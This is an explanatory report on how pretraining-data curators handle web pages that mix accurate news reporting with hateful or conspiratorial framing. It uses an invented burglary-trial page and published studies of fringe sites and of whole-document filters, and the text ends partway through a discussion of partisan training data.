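# Curating web pages that mix accurate reporting with hateful or conspiratorial framing

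## What a mixed page is and what a model learns from it

Developers train large language models on text collected from the web. Before training, they curate the text by deciding which pages to keep, discard, or alter. There are too many pages for people to read, so software does most of the sorting. One common tool is the whole-document filter, a rule or a classifier (a program that assigns labels to text) that keeps or discards each page as a unit.

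A mixed page is a web document that contains both accurate reporting and hateful or conspiratorial framing, where framing means the wording, selection, order and commentary that steer a reader towards a conclusion about the facts. The accurate, checkable statements on the page are its embedded facts. Many of them come from real journalism, because fringe sources, meaning sites that regularly publish hateful or conspiratorial material, need events to comment on. According to *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), reliable and mixed-reliability outlets do the most to set the stories that other sites take up. A filter that can only keep or discard a whole mixed page must either lose the embedded facts or let the model train on the framing as well.

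### An example page

The page described here is invented, as are the site, the trial and the article. It is 400 tokens long, or about 300 words of English. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts.

A fringe source has published an article on a burglary trial. Its author accurately copied most of the text from a news agency's court report and linked to it at the bottom. The author then added material about the defendants' ethnic group and a complaint about the press.

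| Passage | Tokens | Share of page | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court reporting | 240 | 60% | The charges, the evidence, the verdict and the judge's remarks, all accurate |
| Joined sentences | 40 | 10% | Accurate facts about the sentencing, each with a hostile phrase about the defendants' ethnicity attached |
| Hostile generalisation | 80 | 20% | An assertion that criminality belongs to the whole ethnic group |
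| Press complaint | 40 | 10% | An allegation that news organisations agreed to hide the trial from the public |

A span is a run of tokens inside a page, such as a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph. The joined sentences are hard to remove cleanly because they contain the page's only mention of how long the prison terms are, so a curator who deletes them whole also deletes that fact. The press complaint appears a few lines above a link to a press report of the trial, so any reader who follows the link can refute it.

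A whole-document filter must either discard or keep this page. Discarding it removes 240 tokens of sound court reporting, plus the prison terms. Keeping it admits 120 tokens of pure framing, plus the hostile phrases in the joined sentences. Making the filter stricter or more lenient only changes which of the two happens.

### Why the facts and the hostility arrive together

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model works through a very large collection of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that does come next and computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gave the right token a high probability and large when it gave that token a low one. The usual loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: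 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. For the example page the total is

loss = −[ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token 400 | tokens 1 to 399)]

where the upright bar means "given". An optimisation procedure then nudges the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

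Suppose the page correctly reports that the court sentenced the first defendant to six years in prison, and the model gave "six" a probability of 0.05. The loss on that token is 3.0, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make "six" more likely next time, so the model begins to learn a fact. The same procedure also makes the hostile phrase a few tokens later more likely after the name of the ethnic group. All 400 terms in the sum carry equal weight, regardless of whether the tokens are true or decent.

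The model also learns the order of the page, because each prediction depends on the text before it. When a hostile generalisation follows court reporting, training makes that generalisation more likely as a continuation of court reporting. A court report and a page of abuse would not teach that link if they were separate. One page among billions has little effect, and the model mostly retains what recurs. It may therefore retain the link better than the reported facts, because few other pages are likely to state the prison terms in this one trial, while a great many may move from a crime report to a claim about an ethnic group.

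Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, argue that training a model to predict the next token ties its ability to understand text to its ability to generate it. They replaced part of the last four billion pretraining tokens of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, with about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A sentence-level classifier rated 97 million of these tokens as not toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. Definitely toxic sentences therefore made up less than 1% of the four billion tokens, or about 3% with possibly toxic ones included. After ordinary training on the full mix, the model produced significantly more toxic text on 2,000 test prompts than any of the comparison models.

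The same run also had a benefit, because hostile text evidently teaches a model to recognise hostility as well as to produce it. Wang and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The original OLMo, which had seen very little toxic text, did worst, and training it on the harmless Reddit sentences alone did not help.

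For facts, the team trained the model briefly on short answers about fictitious authors, and its share of fully correct replies to questions about them rose from 3.5% to 28.2%. Neither experiment used mixed pages, since the Reddit abuse was not news and the answers about fictitious authors contained no hostile commentary. But both used the ordinary training objective, which gives no reason to expect a model to learn the court reporting on the example page without learning the rest.

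A model may store the facts and the hateful framing it learns from the same page in different ways. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent toxicity differently from factual knowledge. In one experiment it cites, researchers extracted a direction in a model's final-layer activations that corresponds to toxicity, and found components in the later layers that raise or lower toxic output. They also found that a common follow-up stage of training, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, did not remove those components but added small offsets throughout the network that bypass them. If that holds generally, training a model to be less toxic after pretraining leaves much of what it learned in place, which is a reason to curate the page before pretraining.

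### Fact, framing and falsehood

A curator who wants to treat parts of a page differently has to define those parts, and everyday vocabulary doesn't separate them clearly. Framing and falsehood are the easiest to confuse, but a text can frame an issue without making any untrue statement. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines the term as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what should happen next.

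Entman's best illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. They described one of the programmes in two ways, both accurate. When they said it would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it, but when they said 400 people would die under it, 22% did.

Entman adds that frames work by omission as much as by inclusion, which is a problem for any treatment that looks at one page at a time. A site that covers only trials with defendants from one ethnic group is framing by selection, even if every report is faultless. In *Misinformation is not about Bad Facts*, Lee, Booth and colleagues (2024) found something similar on Twitter, where far-right users in Australia often shared articles from moderate outlets, but on a narrow range of topics. So the 240 tokens of court reporting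 on the example page are accurate, but they may still be part of a frame.

In *RCMN*, a study of statements that fact-checkers had examined, Yi (2026) found that fabrication or alteration was the main misleading mechanism in 330 (16%) of the 2,052 messages for which a mechanism was identified. Yi measures misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not each statement is literally true. For example, one post gives correct figures for American poverty under two presidents but leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes, which invites readers to credit one president and blame the other.

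The other 84% were not all true, since exaggeration and misattribution, which are separate categories in Yi's scheme, usually involve a false claim. Unsupported inference and selective omission are the mechanisms that can most clearly mislead even when every sentence is true, and together they account for 870 messages, or 42%. These shares can't be taken as rates for web pages, because politicians and candidates made up the largest group of sources and fact-checkers do not pick their cases at random. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the previews that news outlets show readers before the full article, where most misleading previews do not contradict the core facts.

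The word "misinformation" obscures this distinction because researchers use it in incompatible ways. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses it for false information that people share without meaning harm, and uses "mal-information" for genuine information that people share to cause harm. *Detecting misinformation through Framing Theory* (2024) uses "misinformation" for accurate facts inside a narrative designed to mislead. A "misinformation classifier" could be based on either definition. Under the first, it should ignore the court reporting and the joined facts on the example page, but under the second, those facts are part of what it should catch.

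Under the working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, framing is hateful if it attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are, such as their religion, ethnicity, nationality or gender. This applies whether or not the text is accurate. The definition excludes criticism of states, public officials and religious doctrines, so an angry page about a government is not hateful in this sense. The United Nations also notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, so two careful curators can disagree about which pages are hateful.

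Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories?*, define a conspiracy theory as a claim that the public is being pervasively lied to about some aspect of reality so that a group can pursue a harmful and self-serving agenda. They wanted to replace the common definition, an explanation of an event by a secret plot, because it includes the assassination of Julius Caesar but excludes the flat earth theory. Their definition fits the press complaint on the example page, which doesn't explain the burglary and alleges only that information has been kept from people. Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?*, note that such theories may also blame the media for complicity or incompetence. They don't require a conspiracy theory to be false. Claims about secret plots are wrong more often than other beliefs because such plots leave little evidence, but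 people do conspire and some of the claims could prove true.

Hatefulness, conspiracy and falsehood can therefore each occur alone. A writer can demean an ethnic group while quoting correct arrest figures and without alleging a plot. Another can correctly accuse a company of burying a safety report without attacking anyone for who they are. A third can mistype a prison term. On the example page, the hostile generalisation is hateful, and it is false as a statement about everyone in the group. The press complaint is conspiratorial and false, because the agency published its report. The joined sentences combine hateful phrases with correct facts.

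How good a detector looks depends on which of these a curator is trying to catch. Suppose a classifier flags all 80 tokens of the hostile generalisation on the example page, plus 20 tokens of court reporting in which the judge quotes a threat. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that belong to the target, and recall is the share of target tokens that the classifier flagged. Leaving aside the joined sentences for now, if the target is hateful framing, precision is 80% (80 of 100 flagged tokens) and recall is 100% (80 of 80 target tokens). If the curator also wants to catch conspiratorial framing, the target grows to 120 tokens. With the same flags, precision stays at 80% but recall drops to 67%, because the classifier missed the 40 tokens of the press complaint, which need not contain any abusive words.

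### What to measure in the trained model

Besides keeping or discarding a mixed page, curators can delete spans, let the model read spans without training it to produce them, have another model rewrite the page, or attach a tag that states the page's source or faults. Any of these can make the page look better to a human reader, but the test is how they affect what the model knows, what bias it shows, and how it treats fringe sources that cite real journalism.

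Knowledge is the simplest to test. A tester can ask the model, without showing it the page, what the court decided and how long the prison terms were. How much a curator loses by discarding the page depends on the rest of the collection. The mixed page adds little if the collection includes the agency's own report, but it may be the model's only source for these facts if the report has gone offline or is behind a paywall.

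Bias shows in what the model writes about the ethnic group when the prompt gives no hostile cue. Toxicity scores like those Wang and colleagues used capture some of this bias. They would miss a model that never produces an abusive word but brings up crime whenever a user mentions the group. One would expect a model to learn that association from the layout of the example page.

How a model treats fringe sources matters once people use it. A user might paste in the example page and ask whether it is true. A good answer confirms the verdict and credits the news agency, rejects the generalisation about the ethnic group, and points out that the link at the bottom undercuts the complaint about the press. A model could instead dismiss the verdict because the site is disreputable, or accept the generalisation because the link is genuine. If a model needs some exposure to mixed pages to judge them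 well, as OLMo did to recognise toxicity, discarding them all might well give the lowest bias score and still leave the model worse at answering such questions.

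## How hateful and conspiratorial sites use real journalism

The invented burglary article copied a news agency's report and linked to it. Writers for fringe sources also quote news articles, pick out the true stories that suit them, and put their own headlines or commentary on other people's reporting. A curator needs to know which of these a writer has done, because it determines where the framing appears on the page, or whether it appears there at all.

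### Copying whole articles

For *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, Horne and Adalı (2018) collected more than 54,000 articles that 92 outlets published between April and July 2017. The outlets ranged from the Associated Press to the conspiracy site Infowars. The researchers compared the words in each pair of articles, giving rare words more weight, and treated nearly identical pairs as copies. Sixty-seven of the outlets appeared in at least one such pair. Most copying took place between similar outlets, but Infowars repeatedly copied from the American broadcasters PBS and CNBC.

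The body of a copied article is as accurate as the original, so any framing has to come from the headline or the surroundings. About 59% of the copies had a noticeably different headline. PBS and CBS mainly changed the punctuation, whereas The Gateway Pundit, Truthfeed and several other alternative outlets added negative words and words that signal bias. For example, USA Today reported that Trey Gowdy, the new chair of a congressional committee, planned to put less emphasis on its Russia investigation. A site called Freedom Daily ran nearly the same text under the headline "BREAKING Trey Gowdy Exposes Massive Scam By Hillary And Obama". A curator could remove the framing from that article by deleting the headline.

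Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Different Spirals of Sameness*, repeated the exercise with 713,000 articles that 194 outlets published in 2018. An algorithm grouped the outlets by who copied whom, and one of the five groups consisted mainly of right-wing and conspiracy sites. Its members copied 2,477 articles from the group of mainstream American outlets. This count leaves out articles copied from The New York Times, The Atlantic and MSNBC, because the right-wing sites copied those three so often that the algorithm put them in the same group.

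The Drudge Report made 2,038 of the 2,477 copies, and another site, Western Journal, made 160. Most of the remaining 279 were speeches by Donald Trump or reports of something he had said. The Drudge Report aggregates other outlets' stories, so its readers found sound articles next to conspiracy theories. The mixing happens across the site, and a copied page may contain no hateful or conspiratorial framing.

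The burglary page is closer to partial copying, which the 2019 team detected by looking for pairs of articles with at least 350 characters of text in common. They found, for example, that a pro-Russian aggregator had reused part of a Reuters report about a Senate hearing. But they left articles that blend real and fake news for later work, so their counts don't include the pages most relevant to this report.

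### Quoting and linking

A leaked style guide from The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, tells writers to open with a little commentary, quote a mainstream news source, and close with a little more commentary. They may also interrupt the quotation with their own remarks. According to HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook*, the guide recommends long quotations because they make an article seem as scrupulous as mainstream reporting. This gives writers a reason to quote accurately, since a doctored quotation would be easy to expose. The guide describes one site's intentions and doesn't show how common the format is elsewhere.

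Writers can also quote by embedding a social media post. Horne, Phillips and Koontz (2024), in *Embedding Elites*, examined 121,485 articles from nine reliable and nine fringe outlets in early 2021. They found tweets in 19.9% of the fringe articles and 2.3% of the reliable ones. They then read 410 articles on topics where tweets were common. In this sample, 34.4% of the fringe articles and 21.4% of the reliable ones embedded a tweet from another news outlet.

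Some articles were little more than a list of five to 15 tweets with a few sentences around them. These made up 15.4% of the fringe sample and 7.1% of the reliable one. In such a list, a writer can make genuine tweets look like a debate or a consensus among people who never spoke to each other. Most reliable outlets leaned left or towards the centre and most fringe outlets leaned right, so political leaning may explain some of the difference.

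*A Golden Age* (2023) covers several categories of conspiracy site, including September 11, flat-earth and UFO sites. In each category, the sites together linked to at least 171 authentic news sites and at least 136 misinformation sites. A link count doesn't show whether a writer cited a newspaper as proof or linked to it to attack it. A curator would have to read the surrounding sentence to tell.

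### Covering the same events

Fringe sites also cover many of the same events as other outlets. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* examined 4,076 sites from January 2022 to July 2023, which a ratings website had classed as reliable, mixed or unreliable. The study used software to split 29 million articles into passages of up to 100 words and group the passages by event into 146,212 stories. Of these stories, 62.5% appeared on both reliable and unreliable sites.

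The researchers estimated which sites had borrowed stories from others by looking at the order in which sites published on each story. By this measure, unreliable sites took 32% of their borrowed stories from reliable sites, while reliable sites took 10% of theirs from unreliable ones. Because the method does not compare wording, a site counted as borrowing a story may have copied an article or may have reported the same event later.

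Unreliable and reliable sites differed more in the attitudes they expressed than in the events they covered. Among articles discussing vaccines, a stance classifier rated 23.8% of those on unreliable sites as anti-vaccine, compared with 7.1% on reliable sites. For Ukraine, the figures were 31.9% and 12.9%. The researchers did not check the articles for accuracy, so these figures measure slant but not how much accurate reporting the slanted articles contained.

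Sometimes these sites use a mistake by the press. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali describe a November 2018 Guardian report that Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign manager, had secretly met WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. Both men denied it, and other journalists criticised the report for relying on anonymous sources. Natural News, The Gateway Pundit and other conspiracy sites then published several articles calling the story fake. They had grounds to doubt this report and used it to support their usual claim that the mainstream media can't be trusted. A classifier that treats every attack on the press as false would misclassify such pages.

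### Choosing true stories that suit a narrative

In November 2022 The Washington Post published an article headlined "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but it left out that most Americans were vaccinated by then. Suppose that in a population of one million, 900,000 people are vaccinated and 20 in every 100,000 of them die, for a total of 180 deaths. If the death rate among the 100,000 unvaccinated people is five times as high, 100 of them die. Vaccinated people then account for 64% of the deaths, even though their risk of dying is one-fifth that of unvaccinated people.

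*Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) introduces its argument with this headline. People who shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites were disproportionately likely to share the Post article too. Without the context, the headline seems to show that the vaccine doesn't work, and the Post later changed it. The article appeared a year after the period covered by the main analysis, so it illustrates the argument but is not part of the measured result.

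The team used a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users whom earlier researchers had matched to voter records. They collected the news articles the panel tweeted between May 2018 and November 2021 and kept the roughly 420,000 that at least 20 users had shared. About 24,000 of these came from 276 sites that the rating organisation NewsGuard lists as regularly publishing false content. The team called these articles fake news and treated all other outlets as reliable.

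They then paired each fake article with each reliable one and counted the users who had shared both. Popular articles have many sharers in common by chance, so the team adjusted each count for the popularity of both articles to get a co-sharing score. Ten common sharers produce a higher score if about 25 people shared each article than if about 250 did. The co-shared group was the about 91,000 mainstream articles with a score in the top 1%. The control group was about 51,000 articles from the same outlets, none with a score in the top 5%.

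To compare the content of the two groups, the team used software that reduces a sentence to who did what to whom. For example, it extracted "vaccine cause shingles" from a sentence about a shingles vaccine. The team ran the software on the fake articles and on claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and got a list of more than 27,000 narratives that recurred in fake news or appeared in a false claim.

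Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 narratives from the list (2.2% of all their narratives), compared with 0.58 (1.3%) for control articles. The team regards the control figure as noise, because any two news texts have some language in common. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of 18 tests with different sets of outlets and narratives. Right-leaning articles contained more of the listed narratives, but co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing one after the team controlled for the politics of each article's audience.

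The difference is modest, and a match does not make an article misleading. One narrative on the list, "russian hack dnc", refers to the theft of Democratic Party emails, which the official American investigation concluded Russians did commit. The software also reads one sentence at a time, so it counts a false claim even if the next sentence refutes it. The team also did not compare articles on the same topic, so the co-shared group may contain more vaccine narratives because more of its articles are about vaccines. This last limitation matters less to a curator, since choosing the topic is part of framing by selection.

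The team's case studies show how people use such articles. In August 2020, shortly before an election in which many people voted by mail, The Washington Post published a history piece about a plot to use mail-in ballots against Abraham Lincoln in 1864. Among users who had shared fake news about voter fraud, it became the most shared of the Post's 99 articles on the subject. Others posted a local report that a mail carrier in West Virginia had pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, as if one case proved that fraud was widespread. People also shared a 2017 NPR article about mutant strains of the polio vaccine years later as evidence against covid vaccines.

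Users with a record of sharing fake news rarely seemed to share mainstream articles in order to criticise them. The team had three annotators read 100 tweets in which such users had posted an article from a trustworthy source. A majority of the annotators saw criticism of the article or its outlet in only three tweets.

French data also suggest that people who spread fake news read the established press. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), 23.3% of tweets from users who relayed fake news linked to a French media outlet, compared with 13.7% for other users. Mainstream outlets made up a smaller share of the first group's media links (52% against 62%). But because that group linked to the media more often, about 12% of all its tweets would have linked to a mainstream outlet, against about 9% for other users.

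### Topic and style among far-right users

Lee and colleagues studied how the news articles that far-right users share differ from other articles. They matched the links in 3.7 million tweets from 1,496 Australian far-right users to 214,754 articles from Google News and found 11,643 that the users had shared. They then compared these with articles from far-right and moderate publishers by counting words in 117 categories.

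Words about politics made up 2.8% of the text of the shared articles, compared with 1.4% in far-right publishers' top stories and 1.3% in moderate publishers'. Words about nations, ethnic identity and money were also more common in the shared articles. Lee and colleagues concluded from these differences that the shared articles covered a narrow range of topics. They did not compare these users with other politically active people, who might also share more political news than the average publisher prints, so the narrow range may not be unique to the far right.

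Far-right and moderate publishers differed little in these word counts. Out of 468 comparisons across four topics, 21 showed a significant difference, and most of those were small or moderate. However, the sample contained at most 148 far-right articles on any topic, so the test could easily have missed real differences. The team also scored articles on a Trust Index, which measures how many of the known details of an event an article includes. Scores did not differ much between left-leaning and right-leaning publishers, but an article could score well while getting some of those details wrong.

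To compare writing styles, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to sort articles into those produced by far-right publishers, those produced by moderate publishers, and those shared by far-right users. It used features such as grammar, punctuation and the vocabulary of grievance. The classifier easily recognised the far-right publishers' articles but often confused the shared articles with the moderate publishers' work. Some articles belonged to two of these sets, and the classifier may have learned the house styles of particular publishers. Still, the confusion fits the rest of the evidence. It suggests that much of what these users shared reads like ordinary news, so a filter trained to recognise far-right prose would probably let it through.

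### What selection means for a curator

Goel and colleagues and Lee and colleagues studied what people share, which is only indirect evidence about web pages. When someone posts a Washington Post article with a misleading comment, the comment appears on Twitter and the Post's page doesn't change. The studies make it likely that people who write for fringe sites choose articles in the same way, but they don't measure this. A direct count would need a random sample of pages from a web crawl, with each page labeled for accurate reporting and for hateful or conspiratorial framing. None of the studies described here took such a sample, so they don't show what share of a training collection consists of mixed pages.

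Framing by selection can distort what a model learns even if no sentence is false or hostile. Suppose a news agency publishes 5,000 accurate court reports, and 500 of them concern defendants from one ethnic group. A fringe site republishes only those 500. In a collection that includes both sites, the group appears in 1,000 of 5,500 reports, or 18% instead of 10%. A model trained on the collection would learn a stronger association between the group and crime.

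Span-level treatments don't work here because no passage on any of the 500 pages is a problem on its own. A curator can notice the selection only by looking at the whole site and at the stories missing from it.

Deduplication, a routine step that removes repeated text from a training collection, can undo the distortion if the copies are verbatim, but it will miss many reports that the site's writers have reworded. In that case, a curator could compare the site's mix of topics with that of general news outlets and limit how many of its pages enter the collection. This would lose few facts as long as the collection includes the agency's own reports.

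## What whole-document filters do to these pages

Developers usually run several whole-document filters in sequence, starting with those that take the least computation. A site blocklist checks only the page's address, and a word list requires only a text search, while toxicity and quality classifiers have to score the text. A page enters the training collection only if it passes every filter.

The table shows what each filter would probably do with the invented burglary article. Discarding the article loses 280 tokens of text that contains facts, including the joined sentences, while keeping it admits 120 tokens of pure framing.

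| Filter | What it examines | Likely result for the example page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site blocklist | The web address | Discards it if the site is on the list, otherwise keeps it |
| Word list | Single words and short phrases | Keeps it, unless someone quoted in the court report swears |
| Toxicity classifier | Abusive wording | Keeps it at a lenient threshold, may discard it at a strict one |
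| Quality classifier | Resemblance to reference texts | Keeps it if the filter is lenient, probably discards it if the filter selects for educational text |

### Site blocklists

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts their filtering methods into eight types. It lists only Falcon under site blocklists. Blocklists may be more common, because many developers say little about their filters. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention filtering harmful content.

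A curator who wants to block fringe sources could start from existing ratings of news sites. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses a dataset that combines six rating databases into one reliability score for each of 11,520 news domains. Domains below 0.33 count as unreliable, those from 0.33 to 0.66 as questionable, and those above 0.66 as reliable. In the study's own sample of sites that Telegram users linked to, the median score was 0.63. Blocking everything below 0.66 would therefore remove more than half of those sites, while blocking only the unreliable ones would keep every questionable site.

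A blocklist removes pages by site, whatever the page contains. If the site in the example is on the list, the curator loses the prison terms along with the abuse, as well as any page where the site copied an agency report verbatim. If nobody has rated the site because it is new or small, the whole page passes to the next filter.

### Word lists

The best-known word list is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Google used it to make C4, a collection filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4's developers removed every page that contained any word on the list (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*).

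The example page would probably pass the filter, because a writer can call an entire ethnic group criminal and complain about the press without using an obscene word. A listed word is most likely to appear in the court reporting, where the judge quotes a threat. If that threat contains an obscenity, the filter discards the page because of an accurate quotation. An accurate report of a sexual assault trial would run the same risk.

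Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this list on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a named person. The most common matches were mostly sexual terms, such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". They also tested a list of terms from HateBase, a database of hate speech vocabulary. Its most common matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A history of the slave trade would match that list many times.

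In April 2023, The Washington Post published an analysis of the 15 million websites in C4. The sites included white supremacist, anti-trans and Russian propaganda sites, even though C4's developers had applied both the word list and some simple rules for text quality. An article that expresses hostility in ordinary vocabulary and complete sentences passes both filters. Their presence doesn't show how many of these sites' pages were hateful or mixed.

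### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores each page, and the developer discards pages that score above a threshold. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API, whose developers trained it on online forum comments that human annotators had marked for obscenity, insults, threats and negative remarks about identity. The hostile generalisation on the example page is a negative remark about identity, so it should score fairly high. The press complaint should score low because it contains no abuse.

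What happens to the page depends on how the passages combine into one score. Suppose the classifier would give the hostile generalisation 0.8, the joined sentences 0.5, the press complaint 0.2 and the court reporting 0.05. If the page's score is the average over all tokens, it is

(80 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.2 + 240 × 0.05) / 400 = 0.26

Longpre and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95, and a page with a score of 0.26 passes all of them. If the developer instead uses the score of the worst passage, the page fails at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 but passes at 0.9 and 0.95. Real classifiers do not simply average passage scores, and longer pages do not always score lower. In C4, the pages Longpre and colleagues classed as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average page.

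What gets removed also depends on the classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers on the same sentences. Perspective API flagged 459, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier that Dolma's developers use on single sentences flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed very different text.

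### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers are meant to identify text worth keeping. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from three reference collections: Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Pages that more closely resembled these collections were more likely to enter the training data.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from its published description and tested which kinds of writing it scored highly. On 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised the score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. The scores did not correspond to factuality ratings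 of news sources.

These preferences explain why a well-written fringe page can pass. Its author often writes at length about politics in the third person. News sites such as the BBC, The Guardian and The Washington Post were also the most common sites in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, so a page that copies 60% of its text from a news agency closely resembles the pages the classifier learned to accept.

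Stranisci and Hardmeier checked whether quality filters of this type remove harmful text as a side effect. They counted a sentence as harmful if one of their word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged it. A filter that used Wikipedia as its reference kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the harmful ones. A filter that used the Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones, which raised the harmful share of the text by about a quarter (69.3 / 55 = 1.26). Many of the sentences counted as harmful probably contained sexual words but no hatred, given what the larger word list matches.

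More recent classifiers score pages for educational value, usually from 0 to 5. Developers train these small classifiers to imitate a large language model's ratings of a sample of pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three of them on 100,000 web pages. A language model rewrote each page in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and the classifiers scored both versions.

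The rewritten pages scored higher on average with all three classifiers. For the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas examined. Between 5% and 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing at the usual threshold of 3. Automatic rewriting sometimes changes content by mistake, which could account for part of the gain. Even so, a fringe writer who adopts an encyclopedic tone would probably score somewhat higher too.

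The example page would probably still fail at a threshold of 3, because an average web page scores only about 1.2 and a burglary trial is not very educational. The classifier would then remove the page for its low educational value rather than its framing, and it would also remove the news agency's own report of the trial. A conspiracy article written as a history lesson might score higher than both.

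These classifiers also read at most 512 tokens at a time. The example page fits, but many articles are longer. If a developer scores only the beginning of each page, the score for a page that opens with 600 tokens of copied reporting and ends with commentary will reflect only the reporting.

### The costs of discarding pages

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections from C4 and another collection, the Pile. In one set of experiments, they varied only how strictly a toxicity or quality classifier filtered the text. They then trained each model further on particular tasks and tested it.

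Stricter toxicity filtering produced models that generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The models that recognised it best had trained on data with the least toxic pages removed. Wang and colleagues' experiments with OLMo suggest the same.

Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on question answering, including questions unrelated to toxicity. The table gives the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

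| Filter applied to C4 | Share of data kept | Change in question answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove pages with toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Remove pages with toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.7% |
| Remove the least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
| Remove the lowest-quality pages, lenient | 91% | +2.5% |
| Remove the lowest-quality pages, stricter | 73% | +1.2% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the toxicity filters may have lowered scores because they left less data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the stricter quality filter left even less and still improved scores. Some of what the toxicity filters removed must have been useful. The differences are small, though, and training cost too much for the team to repeat the experiments many times.

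Quality filtering made the models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to produce it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that quality filters keep a disproportionate share of harmful sentences, which could partly explain the second effect. It cannot be the full explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages also made models more toxic.

None of these tests measures knowledge of facts that appear mainly on fringe pages. They cover subjects such as Wikipedia topics, academic knowledge and common sense, which many other pages also discuss. So they can't show whether a model failed to learn the outcome of a local trial because a filter removed the only free page that reported it.

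Filters also change who appears in the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and linked the names to a database that gives gender and origin. They split the people into four groups: Western men, Western women, and men and women with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities such as African Americans.

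C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For the other two groups, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. The Dolma classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men. Perspective API removed only 0.13% and 0.11% respectively, a negligible difference. Quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women.

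Part of the difference comes from pornography. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often, though it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. A developer may want those sentences removed, but a word list treats a sentence that degrades a woman the same as one that reports on her work. Separating them would require a classifier that can distinguish promotion from discussion.

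This method counts only named people, so it doesn't directly measure text that discusses an ethnic group as a whole. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work on C4 that did examine such text and found that filtering was associated with fewer mentions of vulnerable groups. With mixed pages, a filter could remove accurate reporting about a group because hostile writers also discuss that group. The model would then be trained on less information about the people it is supposed to treat fairly.

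### The costs of keeping pages

If a filter lets mixed pages through, the model trains on framing that may contain no toxic words. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They took RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in missing words, and continued its pretraining on four partisan collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit posts and right-leaning Reddit posts. They first removed text that a hate speech classifier had flagged. The remaining text differed in topic, emphasis and opinion but contained little open abuse.

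The team measured each model's politics with a questionnaire whose social scale runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. The team then trained every version on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation, so any difference in the results had to come from the partisan text or from chance.

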